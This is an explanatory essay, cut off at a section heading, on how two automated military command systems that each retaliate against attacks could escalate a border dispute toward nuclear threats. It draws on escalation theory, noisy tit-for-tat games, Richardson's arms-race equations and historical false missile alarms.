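# How two automated command systems could escalate a dispute to nuclear threats against human intent

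## What an automated exchange of strikes would be

An automated exchange of strikes is a series of attacks and counter-attacks between two states in which software on each side chooses the reply, or recommends it so fast that the officer who approves it adds little to the decision. In ordinary retaliation, someone reports the damage, officers disagree about what it means, and a minister decides whether to strike back or wait. If most of those people were removed, a border incident could in principle escalate, reply by reply, until both states threatened each other with nuclear weapons, even though both governments wanted only a quiet border.

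No two automated command systems are known to have exchanged strikes in this way, so claims about the scenario rest on theory, simulations, or events that only partly resemble it.

### Two states and two border systems

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, dispute a stretch of border. Each has installed a border-defence system with one standing instruction, to answer every attack. When something explodes on A's side, A's system collects the sensor reports, assesses the damage and chooses a reply, which it can carry out within ten minutes. B's system works the same way. Each state has deployed 1,000 autonomous weapons along the border, such as drones that can find and hit a target without a pilot. Both states also have nuclear weapons. Both governments want the dispute to stay small, and each intends its system to deter the other side from attacking.

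The ten minutes and the 1,000 weapons are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real force. It matters more that neither government wants a war, since a war that A wanted would need no further explanation. If two unwilling governments end up in a large war, the cause must be the instruction itself, bad sensor data, the pace of the exchange, or the way the two systems interact.

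A and B have installed automated command systems, meaning software that chooses or recommends military responses for a whole force or sector. Autonomous weapons work at a lower level. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention once a person has switched it on. Its sensors pick up heat, movement or a radar signature, and it fires if the reading matches a stored "target profile". A landmine meets this definition. A command system handles broader questions, such as how large the next day's counter-attack should be. The ICRC's definition excludes decision-support software. So if A's soldiers fired every shot by hand, but always at the targets and on the scale that a program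 had recommended, A would have no autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense and could still end up in an exchange much like the one described here.

How much control people have over an automated system depends on their role in it. A person is *in the loop* if the system must wait for approval before each action, *on the loop* if the person can stop actions already under way, and *out of the loop* if the person can do neither in time. A colonel with an abort button is on the loop while the screen is clear and the phone line works, but out of the loop if the call comes too late. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call "human-in-the-loop" a vague label for a similar reason. Their example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving at a target and may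 switch between human-authorised and software-run modes as the mission changes. Approval can also become a formality. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as reported by Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Escalation, and whose intention counts

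*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by the US research institute RAND, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence of a familiar kind may therefore not count as escalation, while a minor act may count heavily if it affects something the other side cares about. RAND adds that these thresholds exist in people's minds and that often nobody has formed them before the event. For example, American analysts cannot say with certainty how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites. A government can put off such a decision until the event happens, but the programmers of A's system have to give it some answer, even a bad one, before it goes live.

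RAND distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In *deliberate* escalation, a side knowingly crosses a line because it thinks doing so is worthwhile. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of a decisive advantage, but the campaign drew the United States into the war. In *inadvertent* escalation, a side acts deliberately, but the other side sees the act as a bigger step than was intended. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, and Serb leaders saw their use as a major new stage of the war. *Accidental* escalation comes from an act that nobody on the acting side intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for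 months.

These categories assume an actor with intentions, and when software makes the decision, it is less obvious whose intentions count. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an attack to A's system, and the system strikes back exactly as its designers specified. RAND concedes that retaliation for an attack that never happened resembles accidental escalation in some ways, even though the retaliating side chose its response. It seems most sensible to go by the intentions of the people who installed the system. If A's government would have ordered the reply on a correct reading of events, and B mistakes it for something larger, the escalation is inadvertent. If a malfunction caused the reply and no one in A would have ordered it, the escalation is accidental. Many cases will fall between the two.

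Distinguishing between kinds of escalation matters because their remedies differ. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to prevent an act by persuading the other side that acting will leave it worse off, either because it will be punished or because the act will fail. Deterrence can restrain deliberate escalation, but it does little against inadvertent escalation because, as RAND points out, the escalating side does not realise that it faces a choice, so it does not weigh the consequences.

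*Compellence* is a threat meant to force an act, such as a withdrawal. The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1967 for this purpose. Planners hoped that steadily heavier raids would make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but Hanoi kept supporting it. The instruction that A and B gave their systems is a deterrent as long as nobody attacks. After the first strike, each reply also amounts to a demand that the other side stop, so the same rule has to both deter and compel, but the other side's system has orders to respond with another strike.

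### Kahn's ladder

The usual way to describe how far a conflict has escalated comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, whose book *On Escalation* (1965) arranged hostile acts on a ladder of 44 rungs. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, through six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. The names below come from *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on Baloogan Campaign Wiki that appears to reproduce passages of Kahn's text.

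| Rung | Kahn's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ostensible crisis | One or both sides use the language of crisis, not quite believably |
| 5 | Show of force | One side hints by its acts that violence is thinkable |
| 8 | Harassing acts of violence | Limited and more or less illegal attacks, often through deniable channels |
| 9 | Dramatic military confrontations | A direct test of nerves |
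| 12 | Large conventional war | Heavy fighting in which both sides hold back nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| 15 | Barely nuclear war | A nuclear weapon goes off by accident or without authority, or one side pretends that it did |
| 16 | Nuclear ultimatums | One side convinces the other that it is seriously considering all-out war |
| 31 | Reciprocal reprisals | More or less continual blow-for-blow attacks |
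| 44 | Spasm war | Each side fires without restraint |

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books placed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at only rung 9 of the ladder. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, and nearly all the rungs above it are nuclear. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect magazine, counts "almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons" after that first use.

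A and B would begin around rung 8, with a shot-down drone or a wrecked watchtower. A *nuclear-style threat* is a threat of nuclear use or of non-nuclear damage on a comparable scale, and its nuclear form belongs at rung 16, only eight rungs higher. Kahn ranked a convincing ultimatum above the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon because he was ranking how far the antagonists had committed themselves, not how many people had died. RAND remarks that Kahn gave few rungs to purely conventional fighting, so the ladder is coarsest where A's and B's systems would be operating. An exchange of five drones and an exchange of five hundred might both fit between rungs 8 and 12.

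In a Hudson Institute compilation of his writings, Kahn calls the escalation ladder a "methodological device" and says that none of the paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war is inevitable. RAND objects to the image of a ladder because climbing takes effort, while escalation can happen unintentionally and is usually easier than de-escalation. It prefers the image of people crossing a steep mountainside with total war at the bottom, and observes that accidental de-escalation is practically unheard of. The mountainside is probably the better image for two automated systems, which don't tire and have no reason to pause and check how close they are to total war.

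### What is automated by late 2026

The clearest case of automation in service is close defence against incoming fire. Close-in weapon systems shoot down missiles and other projectiles at short range, and active protection systems protect individual vehicles in a similar way. According to the ICRC, militaries have used both for several years, and almost all autonomous weapons, including these, have a human operator "on the loop" who watches in real time and can intervene. Autonomous weapons also have a narrow use, mostly firing at objects such as missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

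Software that recommends targets or helps with planning is also in use. Using public information up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list as deployed the American Project Maven, a system of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and the Israeli system Lavender. They list Scale AI's Defense Llama, the Chinese ChatBIT and an Indian Army robot for border defence as demonstrated only. Judging by its described role, the robot is the system on their list most similar to the hardware of A and B.

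On 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials it surveyed said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In one of the projects, the Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units when they lose contact with their commanders and must decide quickly, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), in *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır*. The agents assist rather than command, and a battalion operates on a much smaller scale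 than a national border defense, but lost contact and the need for speed are the same two conditions that would tempt a government to let the software decide.

Claims about autonomy in drones go beyond what has been confirmed. Some drones steer themselves in their final approach, locked on to a target that a person has already picked, but the ICRC's definition of autonomy excludes this. A drone choosing its own target is a larger step. Russia has used its Lancet drone widely in Ukraine, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues say only that it "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting.

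The name of a planned American headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, could also mislead. The command is to gather the US military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star commander and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If it works, it will supply cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, like the 1,000 drones in the example. The reported plan includes nothing about software choosing when to retaliate, and none of the sources above describes a fielded system that does what A's and B's systems do for a whole border.

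The public position is that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* states, without naming a source, that no nuclear power has delegated launch authority to AI. The Soviet system Perimeter, intended to secure retaliation even if the leadership died, complicates the history. The Bulgarian site Pogled.info, which like Pravda.Ru is not a strong source, reports in *САЩ, Русия и Китай подготвят съвместно ограничение за изкуствения интелект* that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans, but that Russia was not part of the agreement.

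The declaration that Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is better attested. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which the European Council on Foreign Relations calls modest and non-committal language in *From declaration to feasibility*. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons met soon afterwards and called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The Biden–Xi formula covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so A and B could comply with it fully and still let software run every step of the border fight that brings their leaders to that decision.

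### What there is to go on

Some of the argument is close to mathematics. If two systems each follow a rule for answering attacks, one can work out how they would interact, and the result holds whether or not anybody builds them. Theory is less useful for estimating how likely a state is to adopt such a rule. Kahn wrote that nuclear war lay so far from experience that analogies from history were hard to use, and that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong."

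Simulations fill part of the gap. Researchers have put large language models, AI systems trained on text, in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis and recorded their moves. The results show how real software behaved, but in a game where the designers set the options and no real weapons were involved. Much of the remaining AI literature relies on hypothetical examples. For instance, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a plausible but invented case in which a border patrol system mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

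History is somewhat reassuring, though people were in command in nearly all of its crises. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Fighting between nuclear powers can still move fast with people in charge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which lasted only days, quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. It is uncertain how far the CNAS finding applies to A and B, because it depends on leaders who could refuse permission at the time, and these two governments gave theirs in advance when they switched the systems on.

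## How a rule of returning each blow can run away

A's and B's systems have one standing instruction, to answer every attack, and it can go wrong in two ways. In an *echo*, strikes of the same size keep going back and forth. A single mistake can start one if the two systems copy each other faithfully. In *growth*, the strikes tend to get larger because each reply is, on average, bigger than the attack it answers, by a margin that can be small enough for both sides to miss.

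### One mistake, answered again and again

The standard model of returning like for like is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game of many rounds. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, which here means holding fire or attacking. If both hold fire, each scores 3 points. If both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the victim 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by attacking, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet two attackers each score less than two players who hold fire. Over many rounds, restraint can earn more points because each player can punish an attack in the next round.

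*Tit-for-tat*, as Axelrod (2000) defines it, opens by cooperating and from then on copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, made the rule famous around 1980 with two computer tournaments between programs playing the game. Tit-for-tat won the first against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns. Axelrod credited its success partly to never attacking first, punishing an attack at once and going back to cooperating as soon as the other player does.

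The programs in Axelrod's tournaments never misfired, so an entry that chose to cooperate always did. A border-defence system might misfire, which makes tit-for-tat a less sensible rule than it sounds. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and A's system attacks once by mistake, in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds fire | Holds fire | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Attacks by mistake | Holds fire | 5 | 0 |
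| 3 | Holds fire, copying B | Attacks, copying A | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Attacks, copying B | Holds fire, copying A | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Holds fire, copying B | Attacks, copying A | 0 | 5 |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat until another error breaks the pattern. Each side averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and each attacks only in answer to an attack. The governments of A and B both want a quiet border, so they probably wouldn't value an unanswered attack at 5 points. The echo would continue anyway, because tit-for-tat copies the other side's last move regardless of the score.

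A second error can end the echo if B's system fails to register an attack and so doesn't answer it. But if the second error is that A's system attacks in a round when it should have held fire, both sides attack in that round and in every round after it. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily rare errors drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance over a long game.

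The reason is fairly simple. A's move copies B's previous move, which copied A's move before that, and so on back to the peaceful opening. Suppose that each copy has a small probability e of coming out wrong, as an attack in place of restraint or the reverse. After n rounds of copying, the probability that a player cooperates is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2e)ⁿ

For any small e above zero, the second term approaches zero as n grows, so the players end up cooperating half the time. With an error rate of 1 percent, cooperation falls to 75 percent after 34 rounds and to 57 percent after 100. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the same decline takes about ten times as long, so better sensors would delay it but not prevent it. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common and each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

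Strikes usually come in turn, and mistakes are harder to recover from in the turn-taking version of the game. When both sides play tit-for-tat, each move copies the one before it, so one mistaken attack makes every later move an attack until another error breaks the chain. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that tit-for-tat cannot return to cooperation after a mistake in this setting. Neither can win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

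In experiments with people, reported by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, unintended errors also lowered cooperation when a participant's partner played strict tit-for-tat. Some of Axelrod's entrants seem to have foreseen this problem. Otto Borufsen's program, which came second in the reruns, plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra steps for getting out of alternating attacks. Knight and colleagues think he probably meant them to prevent endless retaliation. The steps helped little against the opponents in the original tournament, where the program came third. Molander's remedy was to forgive some attacks unconditionally.

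### When each reply is slightly larger

Tit-for-tat has only two moves, so it can't show how a small strike becomes a big one. Suppose instead that strikes vary in size. A side's *multiplier* is the size of its reply divided by the size of the attack it answers. Let A's multiplier be p and B's be q. If A opens with a strike of size 1, B replies with q, A answers with pq, B with pq², and A with p²q². Each pair of replies multiplies the strike size by pq, so the strikes grow if pq is above 1, stay the same size if it equals 1, and shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

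The next table starts each exchange with a strike by five of A's drones and gives the size of the 20th reply.

| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Product | Drones in the 20th reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 192 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Fewer than 1 |

In the third row, B answers each of A's strikes with one that is 10 percent weaker. B's government would surely call that restraint, but the strikes still more than double in size. To keep them from growing, B would have to lower its multiplier to 0.83 or less, and it could calculate that limit only if it knew A's multiplier.

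Two booksellers on Amazon demonstrated the point by accident in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen learned that used copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, started at $35.54, while the only two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the prices change. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to cover buying one elsewhere if an order came in.

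The product of the two multipliers is 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. They peaked on 18 April at 23,698,655.93 dollars. The next day profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, evidently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, falling to 134.97 dollars. Under the same two rules, prices would have taken about 51 days to return to the peak. Profnath's price rose even though its program undercut its rival every day, much as B hits back more softly in the third row of the table.

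Eisen inferred the rules from the posted prices, not the sellers' software, but the pattern held for the week he followed it. He adds that neither program had a built-in check on whether its prices made sense. The example demonstrates the arithmetic well, but it is a poor guide to how long a similar escalation would last in a war, because a government can't ignore strikes on its territory the way a seller can ignore an absurd price for weeks at no cost.

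Bordeebook meant to charge more than its rival, but an exchange can also grow when both sides mean to match each other exactly. Suppose that A's and B's systems each overestimate the damage their own side suffers by 20 percent. A sends five drones. B's system measures six drones' worth of damage and sends six. A's system measures those six as 7.2, B's measures the 7.2 as 8.6, and so on. After 10 replies the strikes are about 6 times the size of the first, and after 20 replies about 38 times. If every reply took the full ten minutes, the 20th would come after three hours and twenty minutes. An official on either side who checked the records would find that his own system had returned exactly what it measured and that the enemy had answered each strike with a larger one.

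People behaved in much this way in a laboratory experiment reported in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003). In each of six pairs of volunteers, a motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. The experimenters had told each person to match the force he or she had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 percent per turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to nearly 14 times the opening push.

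To find the cause, a second experiment asked twelve more volunteers, tested alone, to reproduce a force that a motor had applied to one of their fingers. They pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but came much closer when they moved a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and reduces the sensation by about half, so a person's own push feels weaker than an equal push from someone else. Software has no such reflex, but the result is still relevant to A and B because the force grew from a difference in how each person measured given and received force, and this growth needed no anger or wish to win.

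The exchange grows if the systems consistently overrate the damage, or if they act on high readings and disregard low ones. Imprecise sensors alone don't produce growth. If A's and B's systems overrated the damage by 20 percent half the time and underrated it by 20 percent the other half, a typical pair of replies would multiply the strikes by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the exchange would slowly fade.

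No real exchange could follow the curve for long, because weapons run out. Suppose that A and B still overrate damage by 20 percent, that each side starts with 1,000 drones, and that each drone can be used only once. B would then have too few drones left for the 23rd reply, a little under four hours after A sent its first five. In practice the stocks would shrink faster, since some strikes would destroy drones on the ground. The range of the weapons and the number of targets within that range would also limit the exchange.

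When the system reaches its limit on drones, what happens next depends on which other weapons it may use. If it has only drones, the exchange levels off or stops. If its instructions allow it to continue with missiles that reach targets 200 kilometres inland, running out of drones turns a border skirmish into something like the large conventional war on rung 12 of Kahn's ladder. The arithmetic alone cannot produce a nuclear threat, because the system can make one only if somebody has put it on the list of options.

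### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, reached a version of the multiplier condition a century ago. He was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War when he began to describe the causes of war in equations, which he published in 1919. He wanted to explain arms races, not exchanges of strikes. If x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, his model is

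dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms a and b represent the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own arms. The terms g and h represent grievances, and are negative if a country is content. The arsenals settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater, any departure from the balance keeps growing.

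Holding B's arms fixed at y shows the connection with strikes. A's arms then settle at (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of arms in B eventually adds k/a units in A. Likewise, each extra unit in A eventually adds l/b units in B. These ratios are multipliers, and their product exceeds 1 exactly when kl exceeds ab.

In Richardson's model, a multiplier below 1 might come from people getting tired of paying for weapons. It is hard to find anything in A's border system that would have the same effect as the fatigue terms a and b, apart from a shrinking stock of drones or a brake that its designers put in on purpose. Richardson himself called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). He was writing about governments, but his description comes close to a specification for a program with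 a standing order to retaliate.

The model also allows an arms race between two countries that have no quarrel. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that a race can start even when g and h are both negative, if the reaction terms dominate. With k = l = 2, a = b = 1 and g = h = −1, two countries disarm if each begins with less than one unit of arms, and race if each begins with more. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness, meaning a large k or l rather than a large g or h. If so, A and B, with their peaceful governments and highly reactive border systems, are close to his typical case.

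A third state makes it easier for a dispute to escalate. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. For example, three command systems might each answer any strike by another, whoever the target, with a strike 0.6 times as large. Between only two of them, the strikes would quickly shrink toward zero. With all three, each strike draws two replies that together are 1.2 times its size, so the total grows.

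The model has done poorly as an account of real arms races. Richardson tested it on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from 199 million pounds in 1909 to 289 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the total and found a "marvelously good fit" to a straight line, but the plot had only four points. Smith adds that budgets would rise in the same pattern if each country's own arms industry were pushing them up, or if both sides were reacting to a third. He reports that most surveys of later work find limited evidence that pairs of countries follow stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both went nuclear. *Arms Race Modeling*, a statistical study of twelve supposed arms races, found that the two countries' spending was independent in most of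 them.

One test closer to an exchange of strikes, *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process* (Lowe and Alcock, 1969), used total casualties in place of arms spending and reported that the equations could describe the escalation in Vietnam. Lowe and Alcock also expected to show that an escalating limited war is less calculated and more irrational than a declared one, but they could not confirm this.

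This record is evidence against the idea that governments arm by reflex. Ministries plan years ahead, bargain over money and often ignore the neighbour altogether. The record is much less relevant to a program written to answer attacks, because its designers build in the link between action and reaction that researchers have struggled to find in budgets. Budget figures also can't settle whether any military would field such a program.

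### Would a real system follow so crude a rule?

The Fortran program that won Axelrod's second tournament consists, apart from comments and bookkeeping, of a single instruction to output the opponent's last move. A real command system would presumably also take account of the value of the target, the law, the weather, its own losses and what the enemy might do next. But the growth condition depends only on how the size of the reply varies with the size of the attack, however the system computes that reply. A program of a million lines therefore has a multiplier too, even if its designers never wrote one down, and testers could estimate it by running the program on simulated attacks of different sizes.

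Several refinements that sound prudent leave the product of the multipliers above 1. A ministry might want each reply to be somewhat harsher than the attack, so that an attacker never gains from aggression. If one side adds 20 percent and the other matches exactly, the strikes grow as shown in the second row of the table of multipliers. The ministry might instead forbid any reply weaker than the last one, for fear of looking irresolute. Readings that underestimate damage then no longer offset those that overestimate it, so random measurement errors make the strikes grow.

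Tolerance for small incidents is more useful, but only when the exchange starts small. Suppose that both systems still overrate damage by 20 percent but send one fewer drone in each reply. An exchange that starts with four drones now fades out, one that starts with five stays at five, and one that starts with six grows. The rule therefore does little about larger clashes, which presumably worry the two governments most.

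A subtler system might add up all the damage each side had done since the trouble began and strike only to make up the difference. If both systems measured correctly, an exchange that began with a mistaken strike by A would end with B's reply, because the two sides' totals would then be equal. Richardson considered a similar idea, in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, and found that it never produced an arms race. But if both systems overrate the damage they suffer by 20 percent and record their own strikes correctly, each calculates after every enemy strike that it has still suffered more than it has inflicted. The strikes shrink after B's first reply and then grow by 20 percent each time, as they do under plain matching. The 20th reply takes 59 drones instead of 192, so keeping totals delays the escalation.

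A ceiling on the size of any reply does stop growth, but the echo can go on at the ceiling.

More sophisticated rules estimate whether the enemy meant to attack. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a variant of tit-for-tat that compares the number of attacks a player has suffered with the number that errors alone would produce. If the player has cooperated N times and each of the opponent's moves goes wrong with probability e, about eN attacks should happen by accident. The rule divides the excess over that number by the standard deviation, √(e(1 − e)N). With 200 cooperative moves and an error rate of 1 percent, the expected number of accidental attacks is two. Three attacks are only 0.7 standard deviations above that and look accidental, while six are 2.8 above it and look deliberate. If the record is compatible with a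 cooperative opponent, the rule stops retaliating. Used on a border, it could prevent many accidental attacks from setting off rounds of retaliation. However, in the paper's tests the player knows the error rate from the start, while A has no reliable way of knowing how often B's system misfires.

The objection is probably strongest for a system that plans ahead. Such a system could predict that B's system will answer every strike, and hold back because another round would gain nothing. Whether it does depends largely on the goals A's designers gave it and on its model of B. If it predicts that one hard blow will make B give up, it will strike hard, with a multiplier that may be far above 1.2. B's system is programmed to answer regardless, so it will reply with a larger strike. To do better, A's system would need a fairly accurate model of how B's system works, and would have to build it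 from sensor readings in the middle of a fight.

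## How each system can misread the other

Suppose something flashes on A's side of the border at night and a watchtower stops transmitting. A's system has to detect the event from sensor readings, classify it as an attack or something harmless, identify who caused it, estimate what they intended, and choose a reply. An error at any step can make the reply too large, or produce a reply to an attack that never happened.

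Small errors also compound. If the sensors overstate the damage by 10 percent and the planning software adds another 10 percent in case some drones miss, A's multiplier is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. Engineers who tested each part separately might find both errors acceptable.

### Seeing an attack that isn't there

A warning sensor has to be sensitive enough to catch every attack, so it also detects many things that aren't attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, explains that American satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, but that other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North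 America. Four alarms reached more senior officers. Their causes were a falling rocket body, test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip.

The same problem would arise on the border. Suppose that A's sensors register 200 harmless events a day that somewhat resemble an attack, such as a hunter's shot or a stray drone, and that the classifier mistakes only one in 1,000 of them for an attack. It would still raise 73 false alarms a year. If B attacks once a year and the classifier always detects it, 73 of every 74 alarms are false. To cut the false alarms to one a year, the designers would have to reduce the error rate to one in 73,000 events. They could require stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alarm, but then it would miss some real attacks.

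A second sensor of a different kind helps more. If radar wrongly confirms only one in 100 of the cameras' false alarms, the number drops from 73 a year to less than one. The American warning system pairs satellites that detect a missile's heat with radars that track the missile itself. However, the arithmetic assumes that the two sensors fail independently, and a second sensor offers no protection against a fault at the point where their data are combined.

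A fault of that kind occurred on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, is a distortion, according to the same source. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds. After the incident, it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

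The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs in the meantime. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. By one insider's account, he was a minute away from calling President Carter when his assistant rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. People had caused the alarm by testing on a live system, and ended it by checking with the radar sites. Fairly calm relations with Moscow helped by making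 staff sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with twos in the routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts, so the messages reported missiles that didn't exist. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. A program could make these three checks, probably faster than the officers did, if its designers had thought of them.

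The most famous false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, and then four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off cloud tops. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false and reported it as such. Ground radars had found nothing, and he knew that the system had flaws. He also reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, a judgment about American strategy that he could not have drawn from the satellite data.

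It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. After a warning, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible, but the General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The surviving record is fragmentary, and nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, but the Soviet Union had several safeguards besides him. A border system that must reply within ten minutes may have no such safeguards, especially if its designers think that a mistake with five drones would hardly matter.

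A false alarm can also create something real for the other side to detect. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and start a "chain reaction" by alerting their own. One official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. On the border, A's system might respond to a false alarm by launching 300 drones so that B can't destroy them on the ground. Even if A's system cancels the alarm three minutes later, B's radar will already have correctly detected 300 drones.

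### Real aircraft, wrong label

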